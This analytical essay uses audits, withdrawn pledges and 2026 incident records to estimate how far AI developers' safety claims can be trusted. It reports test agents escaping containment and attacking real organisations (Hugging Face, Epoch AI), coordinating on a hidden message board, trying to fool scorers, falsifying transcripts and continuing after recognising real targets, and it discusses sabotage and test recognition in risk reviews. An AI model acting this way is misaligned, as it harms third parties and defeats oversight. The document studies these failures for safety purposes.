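If every kept promise left public evidence, an average score of 53% would mean that companies broke 47% of their promises. If only 60% of kept promises left evidence, companies would have kept about 88%. For weight security, a score of 17% could mean that companies kept two thirds of their promises and documented a quarter of those. Nobody outside the companies knows what share of kept promises left public evidence, so the 47% can't be used as an error rate.

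Some "yes" scores are also too generous. Eight signatories, half of the total, don't make models that produce audio or images, and many of them earned their watermarking points because they had nothing to watermark. Leaving out the watermarking scores for those eight companies would lower the average to 50%. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company did something else that worked against it. Meta earned the child-protection point for its partnerships with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

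Other zero scores may be for things that a company's commitments never required. The first seven signatories limited their commitments to models more powerful than any then available, and several later signatories largely don't develop models.

Public reporting commitments are the best ones to check for broken promises, because a company that promised to publish something and didn't has broken its promise. Companies missed 40 of the 112 points for public reporting, or 36%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, missed 8 of 42, or 19%. Even these rates could be a little high, since companies sometimes bury documents deep in their websites or take them down.

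Eight companies had also published accounts of how they were meeting the commitments, and Wang and colleagues rejected parts of those accounts. Meta counted its public documentation as sharing information with governments and other companies, although the commitment called for more than public disclosure. Salesforce cited a bounty programme for security flaws without specifying that it covered the company's AI systems. These outside checks on claims of compliance are closer to the evidence needed to correct risk claims than a missing document is.

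The study gives each company 30 scores, so we can roughly estimate the correlation between scores from the same company. The spread of company totals implies a correlation of about 0.12, though the equivalent figure for risk claims is unknown. By the formula for clustered samples, the 480 scores then carry about as much information as 107 independent ones. That is a large sample for AI safety, but the scores mainly measure disclosure.

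### The Seoul deadline

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed another set of commitments, including nine that had signed the White House list. According to the law firm Freshfields, each agreed to publish a safety framework before a summit in France in early 2025 and to state in it the thresholds at which the company considered a risk intolerable. Each also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if its protections couldn't keep the risk below those thresholds.

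The Midas Project (2025), a technology watchdog, graded the signatories at the deadline of 10 February 2025. Ten of the 16, including Meta, xAI and the French company Mistral, had not publicly fulfilled every part of the commitment. Six received an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-. The Midas Project found that even companies with published frameworks, such as OpenAI and Microsoft, described their risk thresholds vaguely.

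This record resembles the road data more closely than the White House scores do, because all 16 companies made the same written promise to publish something by a set date, so a missing document is a failure. Ten of the 16 failed, which is 63%, or 61% with the neutral prior used for the other records. However, the Midas Project counted a company as falling short if any part was missing, and someone had to judge whether a published framework was good enough.

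A simpler test is whether a company published a framework at all. The December edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists 12 companies with published policies, ten of them among the original 16. By that test, six of the 16 (38%) had still failed ten months after the deadline. The count depends on what qualifies as a published policy. According to METR's undated page *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, IBM had summarised its existing practices and Samsung had published a framework for AI on its devices, but METR included neither in its list.

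The estimated failure rate again depends on the choice of reference class. All six members of the Frontier Model Forum had published frameworks by December 2025. A regulator who used those six as the class for a leading developer would count no failures and estimate a failure rate of 13%. Using all 16 signatories would triple the estimate to 39%, mostly because of companies that don't build the most capable models.

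### Grades from a campaigning institute

The most recent audit is the summer 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute's staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, organised under 37 indicators in six areas, from testing for dangerous abilities to protection for whistleblowers. Seven outside experts, each covering only some areas, then graded the companies against absolute standards. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each received a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

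The institute concluded that leaders' reassuring public messages at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI didn't match the companies' commercial conduct or their positions on legislation. It called stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". This supports caution about what those leaders promise, but it is a judgement about three companies. It can't be converted into a rate, because the institute doesn't list which statements turned out to be false or say how many turned out to be true.

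The grades don't measure whether companies kept their promises either. DeepSeek did not sign the Seoul commitments and has no published safety framework, so it could get a failing grade without breaking a promise. A company that made many promises and kept most of them would score much better, even though it had broken more.

The institute also campaigns for limits on AI development. It organised a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, and a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe. The 37 indicators include endorsing the 2025 statement and answering the institute's own survey. Both fall under information sharing, which makes up a sixth of the overall grade, so they can't explain why a company fails. A larger concern is that the graders chose their own weights for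 the indicators and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so nobody can recalculate the result under different weights, which is possible with the scores that Wang and colleagues released.

Still, the two audits rank the leading companies similarly. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google come ahead of Meta in both, although the order of Anthropic and OpenAI differs. The rankings agree partly because both audits relied mainly on company documents. The institute says that it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. Only five of the nine companies returned its survey.

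### Anthropic's pledge to pause

None of these audits follows one promise over time. The best-documented promise that a developer later rewrote is Anthropic's pledge to stop development if its safeguards fell behind its models. Anthropic published the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It defined AI Safety Levels, sets of protections that grow stricter as models become more capable. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, under which the AI Safety Levels system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if scaling outstripped the company's ability to follow its safety procedures.

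Version 3.0 replaced that pledge on 24 February 2026, after 29 months. It separates the protections that Anthropic plans to adopt whatever its competitors do from those it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) states that the company can't commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally, but will follow them when it is confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

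The main reason is a collective action problem, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. The danger to society depends on what every developer does. If a careful company stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic said this had not yet happened but that it wanted to prepare for it. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* repeats remarks an executive made to *TIME*, questioning unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

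Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons when it announced the new version. Its thresholds had proved more ambiguous than it expected. In biology, for example, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the tests didn't show that the risk was high, which gave it a weak case for persuading others to act. Governments had moved slowly, and one company alone might be unable to provide some of the protections needed at higher levels. Anthropic cited a RAND report which found that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible". It could have redefined the higher levels to make compliance easy, but it thought this would go against the purpose of the policy.

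The Future of Life Institute's graders called the retreat from pause pledges a "moving goalpost" and said it had undermined safety frameworks generally. The institute urged Anthropic to reverse its change, and found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. Anthropic and OpenAI have since endorsed having the option to pause, but only if well-funded companies in several countries, including China, stop at the same time on terms everyone can verify. The institute objects that nobody has defined what would trigger such a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

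The collective action argument is a serious reason to doubt that one company's pause would make the world safer, but it is much weaker as a defence of the original promise. Anthropic knew in 2023 that it had competitors, and a pledge to stop is most valuable when stopping would hurt the company. Anthropic could reply that it expected its example and growing evidence of danger to win over governments and rivals, which mostly didn't happen.

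### Whether a withdrawn promise is a broken one

Anthropic says the condition for a pause never arose, so it never broke its promise to pause. It publicly announced the change and gave reasons, and the policy had always allowed for revision. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic insider writing in a personal capacity notes that earlier versions warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers weren't making similar ones, but concedes that readers could easily have thought the company was binding itself. The *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) likewise let companies change their approach if they publish their reasons.

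The transport method is stricter. If a ministry raised a road's budget after deciding to build, the method would still count an overrun, even if the ministry had good reasons and announced them openly. Similarly, someone who judged in 2023 how dangerous Anthropic's future models would be, and who counted on the pledge to pause, relied on a protection that was gone by 2026.

The two answers are compatible if the record has separate entries for honesty and reliability. The withdrawal is poor evidence that Anthropic lied in 2023, so a reader shouldn't treat it like a false statement in a system card. But it is good evidence that promised protections may disappear before anyone needs them, so it should count as a failure when the record is used to predict whether protections will stay in place.

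On that second measure, all four leading developers that the institute names have weakened their pledges to pause. Four failures in four cases give an estimated failure rate of 83% with the neutral prior. But the cases are far from independent, since each company can cite the others as a reason to weaken its own pledge. With a correlation of 0.5, they carry as much information as 1.6 independent cases, and the estimate falls to 72%. That is probably still too high for the industry, because the institute did not examine most of the other companies that made similar promises in Seoul.

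A company that drops a pledge to pause may still pause, as OpenAI did in August with some of its work on GPT-6 Astra. A pledge mainly lets outsiders know in advance what a company will do.

### Promises that companies kept

Anthropic says that it kept the earlier part of the same policy by adding its third level of protections, which the policy required, for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The safeguard tests support part of this account, since outside testers have attacked the classifiers that Anthropic built to meet that standard. Anthropic says the policy pushed it to develop the classifiers.

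Version 3.0 also commits Anthropic to publishing a risk report every three to six months, which readers can check from the publication dates. Anthropic released one report with the new policy in February 2026 and another in August, within the limit. It promised outside review in certain circumstances, and METR has since reviewed part of the August report.

Another firm commitment in version 3.0, to maintain or improve the protections adopted in 2025, will be harder to score. For example, Fable 5's safeguards have diverted far fewer biology questions since August 2026. If almost all the questions that now get through are harmless, the change is an improvement, but if some are dangerous, Anthropic may have weakened the protection. An auditor would need samples of those questions to tell which is the case.

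Wang and colleagues also found that companies had kept many of their promises. All 16 had reported what their models could do, and 15 had published which uses they considered inappropriate. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed agreements giving the US government's AI Safety Institute access to their models for testing. They were also the only companies to have published red-teaming that covered every kind of risk named in the commitments.

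Companies seem to keep promises more often when doing so requires little sacrifice or helps to sell the product. Wang and colleagues note that reporting what a model can do also advertises it. The six Frontier Model Forum companies averaged 74% over all 30 indicators, but only 56% on red-teaming and weight security, which bear more directly on catastrophic risk. Secrecy about security could explain some of that gap. Stopping development would require a greater sacrifice than any White House commitment, so a company's success in keeping those commitments is a poor guide to whether it would honour a pledge to stop.

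### When a published framework becomes law

Until recently, a company could abandon its safety framework without legal consequence. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, now requires developers to follow the frameworks they publish if they train models with very large amounts of computing power and have annual revenue above $500 million. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. That is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any of these companies, and far less for the largest, so bad publicity may be the stronger deterrent.

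Several rules in SB 53 would improve a record of developers' promises. One requires a company that materially changes its framework to publish the new version within 30 days, with a justification, so withdrawn promises can be dated. Frameworks change often. The changelog in the July edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* lists eight revisions since 2023, four of them between April and July 2026. An auditor who checks a company's conduct against the wrong version could report a broken promise where none existed, or miss a real one.

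The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about a company's compliance with its own framework, but it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. In Flyvbjerg's terms, it punishes strategic misrepresentation but not honest optimism, so a correction based on past errors would still have a role.

SB 53 does not make every published promise a legal duty. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy uses its own broad definition of catastrophic risk, and the company addresses the requirements of laws such as SB 53 in separate documents, including its Frontier Compliance Framework. A court might therefore ask whether Anthropic had followed the compliance framework, while a reader who remembered the pledge to pause would check the scaling policy. Auditors should score Anthropic's adherence to each document separately.

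Enforcement also gives a company a reason to promise less. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examines 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, partly because new laws increasingly rely on the frameworks to hold companies to account. A legal duty to follow a framework adds little if the framework contains few commitments that a company could violate. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached. Some of these frameworks still lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who could halt a release.

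New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 will add to the record, and the institute now compares companies' practices with the provisions of all three state laws. Common rules should reduce the number of missing cases, because a company covered by them can't avoid a bad score by publishing nothing. A regulator would still need to inspect weight security and other confidential measures privately to learn whether a zero from Wang and colleagues meant that a company had broken its commitment or had kept it without publishing evidence.

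### What keeping a promise says about risk

Whether a company keeps its promises affects whether a protection will exist. It doesn't show whether the protection will work:

chance that a protection holds = chance that it is in place when needed × chance that it then works

Suppose a developer argues that a future model will be safe because a monitoring system will watch it, and a reader is 95% confident the system would work. If developers put promised systems in place only 80% of the time, the chance that the protection holds drops to 76%, so the chance that the safety argument fails rises from 5% to 24%. Under Ord and colleagues' formula, with a claimed risk of 1 in 100,000 and a risk of 1 in 1,000 if the argument fails, the total risk rises from about 6 to about 25 in 100,000.

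For a model already on sale, outsiders can often check directly that a safeguard exists, as FAR.AI did by attacking several models' safeguards, so a company's record of keeping promises adds little. The record matters most for protections that nobody has built yet, such as the stronger security that developers say more capable models will need. It is also more relevant than jailbreak tests to harm from a model's own actions, because developers guard against that harm partly with internal monitoring that outsiders can't see.

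The 80% in this example is an assumption, and none of the audits provides a better figure for burdensome protections. The White House scores don't distinguish companies that broke a commitment from companies that didn't disclose what they did, and the Seoul results mostly measure whether companies published documents. Neither these audits nor the institute's index includes a case in which a company met its own condition for stopping and had to decide whether to stop.

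## Incidents in which containment failed

Containment means keeping a model inside the computer systems its developer has set aside for it. Developers rely on it heavily when they test hacking ability, because they switch off the filters customers would face so that they can measure the most a model can do. In 2026, several test environments failed to contain the models being tested. Outsiders can try jailbreaks themselves but rarely see inside a test environment, so most information about these failures comes from the organisations that ran the tests.

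### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks, to test GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never meant to release. OpenAI (2026) called the setting "a highly isolated environment". Between 11 and 13 July, agents running on the two models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's technical report, they obtained production credentials and some internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI wrote that description on 21 July, after the break-in, so it shows what the company had assumed but is not a forecast published beforehand.

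Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed the break-in first, on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July a security alert led OpenAI's staff to look at their own agents. On 20 July they found that credentials the agents had collected matched ones Hugging Face had already replaced, and OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July.

OpenAI had earlier signs that the environment wasn't sealed. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that an internal team saw an agent with forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call advised that the test needn't stop. After a second alert on 5 July, staff took the affected service offline and revoked credentials, but those leading the response didn't know how much the agents had been communicating. Testing resumed on 7 July, and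 agents were back on the internet the next day. OpenAI concedes that some of these signals could have prompted an earlier response.

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of them joined an unauthorised message board and about 700 took part in the attack. Three investigators from METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and worked from about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' messages.

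METR and OpenAI give somewhat different accounts of why the agents broke containment. OpenAI stresses that the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks, while METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. Agents also looked for ways to alter their own transcripts, and METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it checked. METR's account is more worrying for safety claims because developers use transcripts to find out what a model has done.

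OpenAI had reported a smaller failure the day before it disclosed this one. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), the company had paused a different pre-release model after the model left its test environment and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

### Anthropic's review of its own tests

The Hugging Face case prompted Anthropic to search its records for similar failures. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which the company's models could have reached the internet. Across six of them, models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations.

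Anthropic, unlike OpenAI, wrote down its assumption before the outcome. It told the model in each test's prompt that the setting was a simulation without internet access. The machines were in fact online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the contractor whose test environments it was using, and neither company knew they were.

In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached a database holding several hundred rows of production data. It eventually identified the company as real in its written reasoning, but continued the attack. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, then used credentials taken from one of them. An unreleased research model broke into a third company and stopped once it concluded the target was real. Anthropic thinks this fits a pattern of newer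 models behaving better, but accepts that three uncontrolled cases can't establish the pattern.

The first of these incidents happened in April. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, identified all three cases the next day and published them on 30 July. The two victims it had reached by then hadn't noticed anything.

### Two cases outside the developers' laboratories

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately left its agents' internet access open. AISI explains in its *Incident Report* (2026) that the agents needed to download tools, and that it had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models. It now says it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough. It also hadn't told the agents to leave real people alone, because this instruction hadn't seemed necessary for models trained to behave well.

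Between 25 and 28 July, agents in AISI's tests took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. In the most serious, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project by using invented identities to press a volunteer to approve it. The volunteer refused. AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped the tests within an hour. OpenAI had made the Hugging Face attack public four days before the first of these actions, and Anthropic had halted its own hacking tests two days before it.

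On 20 October, about 40 AI agents run by the research company Trajectory Labs began probing Epoch AI's live website for administrators' credentials, according to andreyex.ru's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* (2026). The company was testing how agents respond to an impossible task. It had asked them for official answers to problems that don't exist in FrontierMath, Epoch's mathematics benchmark, and repeatedly told them never to stop. The researchers moved the agents to a local copy of the site, presumably to contain them, but some reached the real site again. Trajectory Labs identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which Epoch couldn't confirm.

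| Case | What the operator had assumed | Outcome | Harm | Delay before disclosure | Who disclosed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | Tests were highly isolated | About 700 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face | Credentials, internal data and four private code repositories taken | 5 days from the start of the break-in (Hugging Face), 10 days (OpenAI) | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
| Anthropic, from April | Models had no internet access | Six runs breached three organisations | Credentials taken, production data exposed, malicious code run on 15 systems | At least 3 months for the earliest, 6 days after discovery | Anthropic |
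| UK AISI, July | Open internet access was an acceptable risk | 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs | None found | 7 to 10 days | UK AISI |
| Trajectory Labs, October | A local copy would hold the agents (implied) | About 40 agents probed a live website | Repeated attempts on credentials and confidential test data | Up to 27 days | Trajectory Labs and Epoch AI |

OpenAI's delays would be much longer if counted from the first unintended internet access on 26 May, which OpenAI didn't make public until August. Counting from 11 July measures how quickly OpenAI admits to an attack, while counting from May measures how long it was wrong about isolation.

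### The missing denominator

A list of failures can't give a failure rate, which also requires the number of times a model could have got out and didn't. By June 2026, METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* had collected 44 cases in which agents knowingly acted against a user's intentions, 25 of them involving both overreach and deception. These cases can't be turned into a rate because nobody knows how many agent sessions they came from. The public AI incident monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, doesn't have this information either. It also groups cases differently. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) combines Anthropic's six runs and three victims in a single entry.

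Anthropic is a partial exception, because it published the number of runs it reviewed. Incidents occurred in six of the 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500. Four of the six hit the same company in the same scenario, so it is safer to count three incidents, or 1 in 47,000. If the three were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 1 in 230,000 to 1 in 16,000. For OpenAI, METR gives the number of agents only as "tens of thousands", so the rate is rough. The 700 attackers would be 3.5% of 20,000 agents or 0.8% of 90,000. They were also cooperating, so they were hardly 700 separate events.

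Even Anthropic's figure answers only part of the question, because two things have to go wrong for a model to break into a real system:

chance of an incident = chance the boundary is open × chance the model then acts outside its task

Anthropic's 141,006 runs are those in which a model *could have* obtained internet access, but Anthropic hasn't said in how many the connection was actually open. Models abused an open connection in 6% of those runs if there were 100 of them, or 0.06% if there were 10,000.

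Correcting a developer's claim that a test environment is sealed requires another count, the number of environments, because each claim covers every run in an environment. Suppose a developer used 20 environments and one was open. With the neutral prior used for the other records, the estimated chance that the next is open would be 9%. If one of 200 was open, the chance would be 1%. A developer could publish how many environments it used without revealing anything sensitive about its models.

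### Ten of 122 runs

AISI's test helps estimate the second term in the formula, the chance that a model acts outside its task when nothing prevents it. AISI ran one type of challenge 122 times with seven models, and 10 of the runs (8.2%, with a 95% interval of 4.5% to 14.4%) contained unsanctioned actions. The rate varied widely between models. Mythos 5 took all of the unsanctioned actions except two, which GPT-5.6 Sol took in a single run.

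| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% (11% to 35%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% (0.5% to 14.5%) |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% (0% to 8%) |

These intervals are too narrow because they assume that the runs were independent. One agent left public instructions and accounts on GitHub, and later agents found and used them. AISI also traces most of the 19 actions to a single sustained effort by one agent.

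The test conditions limit the result more than the arithmetic does. AISI ran the test with the developers' classifiers off and the internet open. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the task look impossible to solve within its limits. The programmer Simon Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents attacked real targets in such a setting. Customers use these models with classifiers on. OpenAI reports that in its follow-up tests, the tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold when a model ran with ChatGPT's production software and instructions. If the same reduction applied to AISI's test, which it may not, 8% would fall to less than 0.1%.

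So we can learn little from the 8% about what a customer would see, but more about developers' laboratories, where staff test new models with classifiers off. The research model that drove the Hugging Face attack ran under similar conditions, except that OpenAI thought the model had no internet access.

### How nuclear regulators use near misses

Severe reactor accidents are too rare to count, so nuclear regulators also learn from precursors, minor failures that could have been part of a much larger accident. Since 1979 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has reviewed events at American reactors, such as a broken pump or a loss of outside power. For each one, analysts take the failures that happened as given and use a model of the plant to calculate the chance that the remaining protections would have failed too, damaging the reactor core. An event counts as a precursor if that chance was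 at least one in a million, and as a significant one if it was at least one in a thousand. Adding up the chances gives a rough accident rate:

estimated accidents per reactor-year = sum of the precursors' chances ÷ reactor-years observed

Suppose 100 reactors ran for ten years without an accident, but had 20 precursors, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading to one, and another precursor with a 1 in 1,000 chance. These chances add up to 0.003, and dividing by 1,000 reactor-years gives an estimated rate of 3 accidents per million reactor-years.

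A precursor analysis would estimate the risk of catastrophe when a safety argument is flawed, which the other records don't provide. That figure has so far been a guess, and the analysis breaks the guess into steps. Someone analysing the Hugging Face break-in might put the chance that nobody notices in time at 1 in 10, the chance that the developer then fails to shut the agents down at 1 in 10, and the chance that they go on to cause mass harm at 1 in 100. Multiplying these invented figures gives a risk of 1 in 10,000.

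The 2026 incidents provide some evidence about the first two steps. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert three times, on 27 June and on 5 and 19 July, but the company didn't permanently shut down the agents' activity until after the third. Anthropic's failure went unnoticed for about three months. Evidence about the third step is much harder to find. Nuclear analysts know roughly how often a pump fails because they have tested many pumps, but nobody has comparable data on whether an agent that has broken into one company would go on to do something catastrophic.

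The steps may not be independent either. Agents that can falsify their own transcripts make it harder both to notice an attack and to know whether a shutdown has worked. If the first two failures in the example always occurred together, the risk would be 1 in 1,000, ten times as high.

An AI version would also need investigators with far more access. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR thinks they need, including the ability to run the models involved, complete transcripts, staff interviews, and searches of training data to find out how often similar behaviour occurred there. In its August investigation, METR had some of this access for six days. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, METR's report as posted on the forum LessWrong, objected that OpenAI had set very restrictive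 terms, and asked for the kind of access that American air-crash investigators have, compulsory above a set severity. California's SB 53 already requires developers to report the gravest incidents to the state, but a precursor programme would depend on regular reports of less serious ones.

Besides supplying figures for risk estimates, a programme of this kind can pass on warnings, and reactor history shows why that matters. In 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, but realised their mistake in time. In 1979 a similar valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the operators there made the same mistake, and part of the core melted. Nobody had passed the warning from Ohio on to them. AISI's July tests went wrong days after two developers had discovered that their agents were attacking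 real targets. A duty to alert other testers at once might have stopped those tests.

### Whether small failures foretell a large one

Anthropic has a reasonable case that its incidents weren't small versions of a catastrophe. It saw no model pursuing a goal of its own. The models did the tasks they were given, mostly while treating real systems as simulated, and Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. A safer prompt and a closed connection would probably have prevented them. The Hugging Face agents were trying to get a passing score, which isn't a reason to cause mass casualties.

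A nuclear regulator would accept part of this. A worker slipping on wet stairs in a reactor building isn't a precursor, because falls don't lead to meltdowns. An event is a precursor if it includes steps that the severe accident would also need. To cause a catastrophe through its own actions, a model would probably need to get past its boundaries, gain access to other people's systems, carry on after recognising that it had gone too far, and avoid detection. The Hugging Face attack included all of these to some degree. METR describes agents joining in although they recognised that the attack was outside their task. Opus 4.7 also continued after identifying its target as real, which is hard to explain by a bad connection.

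The disagreement is about whether an agent that ignores a boundary to pass a test would also ignore one when lives were at stake. There is some evidence that agents differ. One OpenAI agent declined to join the attack because it judged another agent's activity malicious, and Anthropic's newest model stopped by itself. But no agent faced a choice in which continuing would obviously have killed people, so the incidents can't resolve the disagreement. Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a blog post by one of the investigators, calls the attack "a major warning shot" that might be the last, and OpenAI also calls it a warning shot. The attack seems like a good reason to act, but it doesn't measure the risk of catastrophe after a break-in, which could still be 1 in 100 or 1 in a million.

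I would use these incidents to raise the estimated chance that a safety argument based on containment is flawed, but I would still treat the risk of catastrophe given such a flaw as very uncertain.

### Companies that look

Anthropic found its three incidents because it went through 141,006 runs. A company that had the same faults but didn't look would have nothing to report, and a simple count of incidents would make it seem safer. Reports from victims only partly correct this. Hugging Face and Epoch AI noticed the agents on their own, but the two organisations that Anthropic reached had not, and might never have known without Anthropic's review.

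The bias also affects how investigators write. METR admits in a footnote that it knew its report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in, and that this influenced its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. METR needs good relations with companies to get access. It was also planning to review the Anthropic and AISI incidents, so its judgement may shape the outside account of three of the four cases in the table.

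Incidents should count against a developer even if it discloses them, since otherwise it could escape any penalty for poor containment by announcing it. Aviation and medicine often protect individuals who report mistakes, but a record meant to correct claims has to include the mistakes. The record should divide incidents by the number of runs reviewed. Anthropic's six in 141,006 looks fairly good beside AISI's 10 in 122, although the conditions differed too much for the two to be ranked against each other. If a company has reviewed no runs, the record should list its rate as unknown, not zero. A regulator who needs a number could assign that company the worst rate on record, as it could for a developer that refuses outside testers.

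The scoring should also separate the failure from its disclosure. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach notes that OpenAI later updated its report to add that agents had used four accounts on other services, and argues that dated corrections are not evidence that public reporting has failed. If every correction counted as a new error, a company would do best to publish one vague statement and never update it. The time between discovery and disclosure is a fairer measure of candour than the number of corrections. Anthropic disclosed six days after discovery. OpenAI disclosed one day after it linked its agents to the Hugging Face incident, though it had known of some unauthorised internet access since May.

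### How many independent cases

The four cases in the table overlap. Mythos 5 appears in Anthropic's and AISI's incidents, and GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's and AISI's. Irregular, which ran the environments in Anthropic's cases, also had an incident involving OpenAI's models. Dubach reports that OpenAI described that incident as separate from the Hugging Face attack. AISI was one of two testing organisations that disclosed further cases on 4 August, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). A fault in one contractor's set-up can therefore appear in several developers' records.

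The cases also had similar causes. In three of the four, agents faced tasks that were impossible or seemed so. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. AISI's faulty prompts had a similar effect, and Trajectory Labs deliberately made its task impossible. In Anthropic's cases, two of the models searched elsewhere after failing to reach the intended target. If the correlation between cases is 0.5, the four provide as much evidence as 1.6 independent cases, and given this much overlap the correlation could well be higher.

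The common cause does at least suggest how to correct a developer's claim that its tests are safely contained. The developer should show what its agents do when a task can't be solved, since that is when agents most often went out of bounds. An uneventful record on solvable tasks deserves much less weight.

Of the records so far, this one is the most relevant to claims about a model's own actions, especially claims that rely on isolating the model or reading its transcripts. It is less relevant to misuse, though it shows what a criminal could do with the same models and no filters. It also concerns models under test more than released models. AISI found no clear sign of similar behaviour outside testing, and OpenAI says the automatic reviewer in its products would have flagged many of the agents' dangerous actions. A developer could fairly ask readers to correct its claims about a released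 product less than its claims about what happens inside its laboratory.

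## Outside reviews of developers' own risk reports

The records discussed so far each concern one part of a safety argument, such as a filter or a sealed test environment. In a risk report, the developer claims that the overall risk of catastrophe is low, which is the claim readers most want to correct. METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports with access to unpublished material, so no other record comes closer to catastrophic risk. But METR can offer only its opinion of the risk, not an observed outcome.

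### Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, October 2025

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of Anthropic's models committing sabotage, meaning misaligned actions that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. For example, a model might hide flaws in code, corrupt its successors' training data, or copy its own weights to an outside server. Anthropic's case depended on the claims that Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks, couldn't reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations.

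METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes about ten weeks of work. METR read the unredacted report and a critique by Anthropic's internal stress-testing team. METR also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions and then to let it interview employees who hadn't seen the company's answers. It had completed only one interview when it published the review.

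The list exposed a mistake. Anthropic first answered that it had put negligible training pressure on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Such pressure matters because a model penalised for what it writes may learn to leave out the incriminating parts. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

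METR agreed that the risk was very low, but thought Anthropic had overstated some of its evidence. Opus 4 might pursue a bad goal without writing anything about it, through what METR called "instinctual" reasoning. It might also recognise a safety test and behave well because of it, again without any written reasoning. METR considered serious hidden misalignment unlikely, mainly because Opus 4 had limited abilities and earlier models had given little cause for concern.

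### Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026

Anthropic reached almost the same verdict on Opus 4.6, that the risk was "very low but not negligible", and METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agrees. METR saw the five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of its report and received answers to more than two dozen questions.

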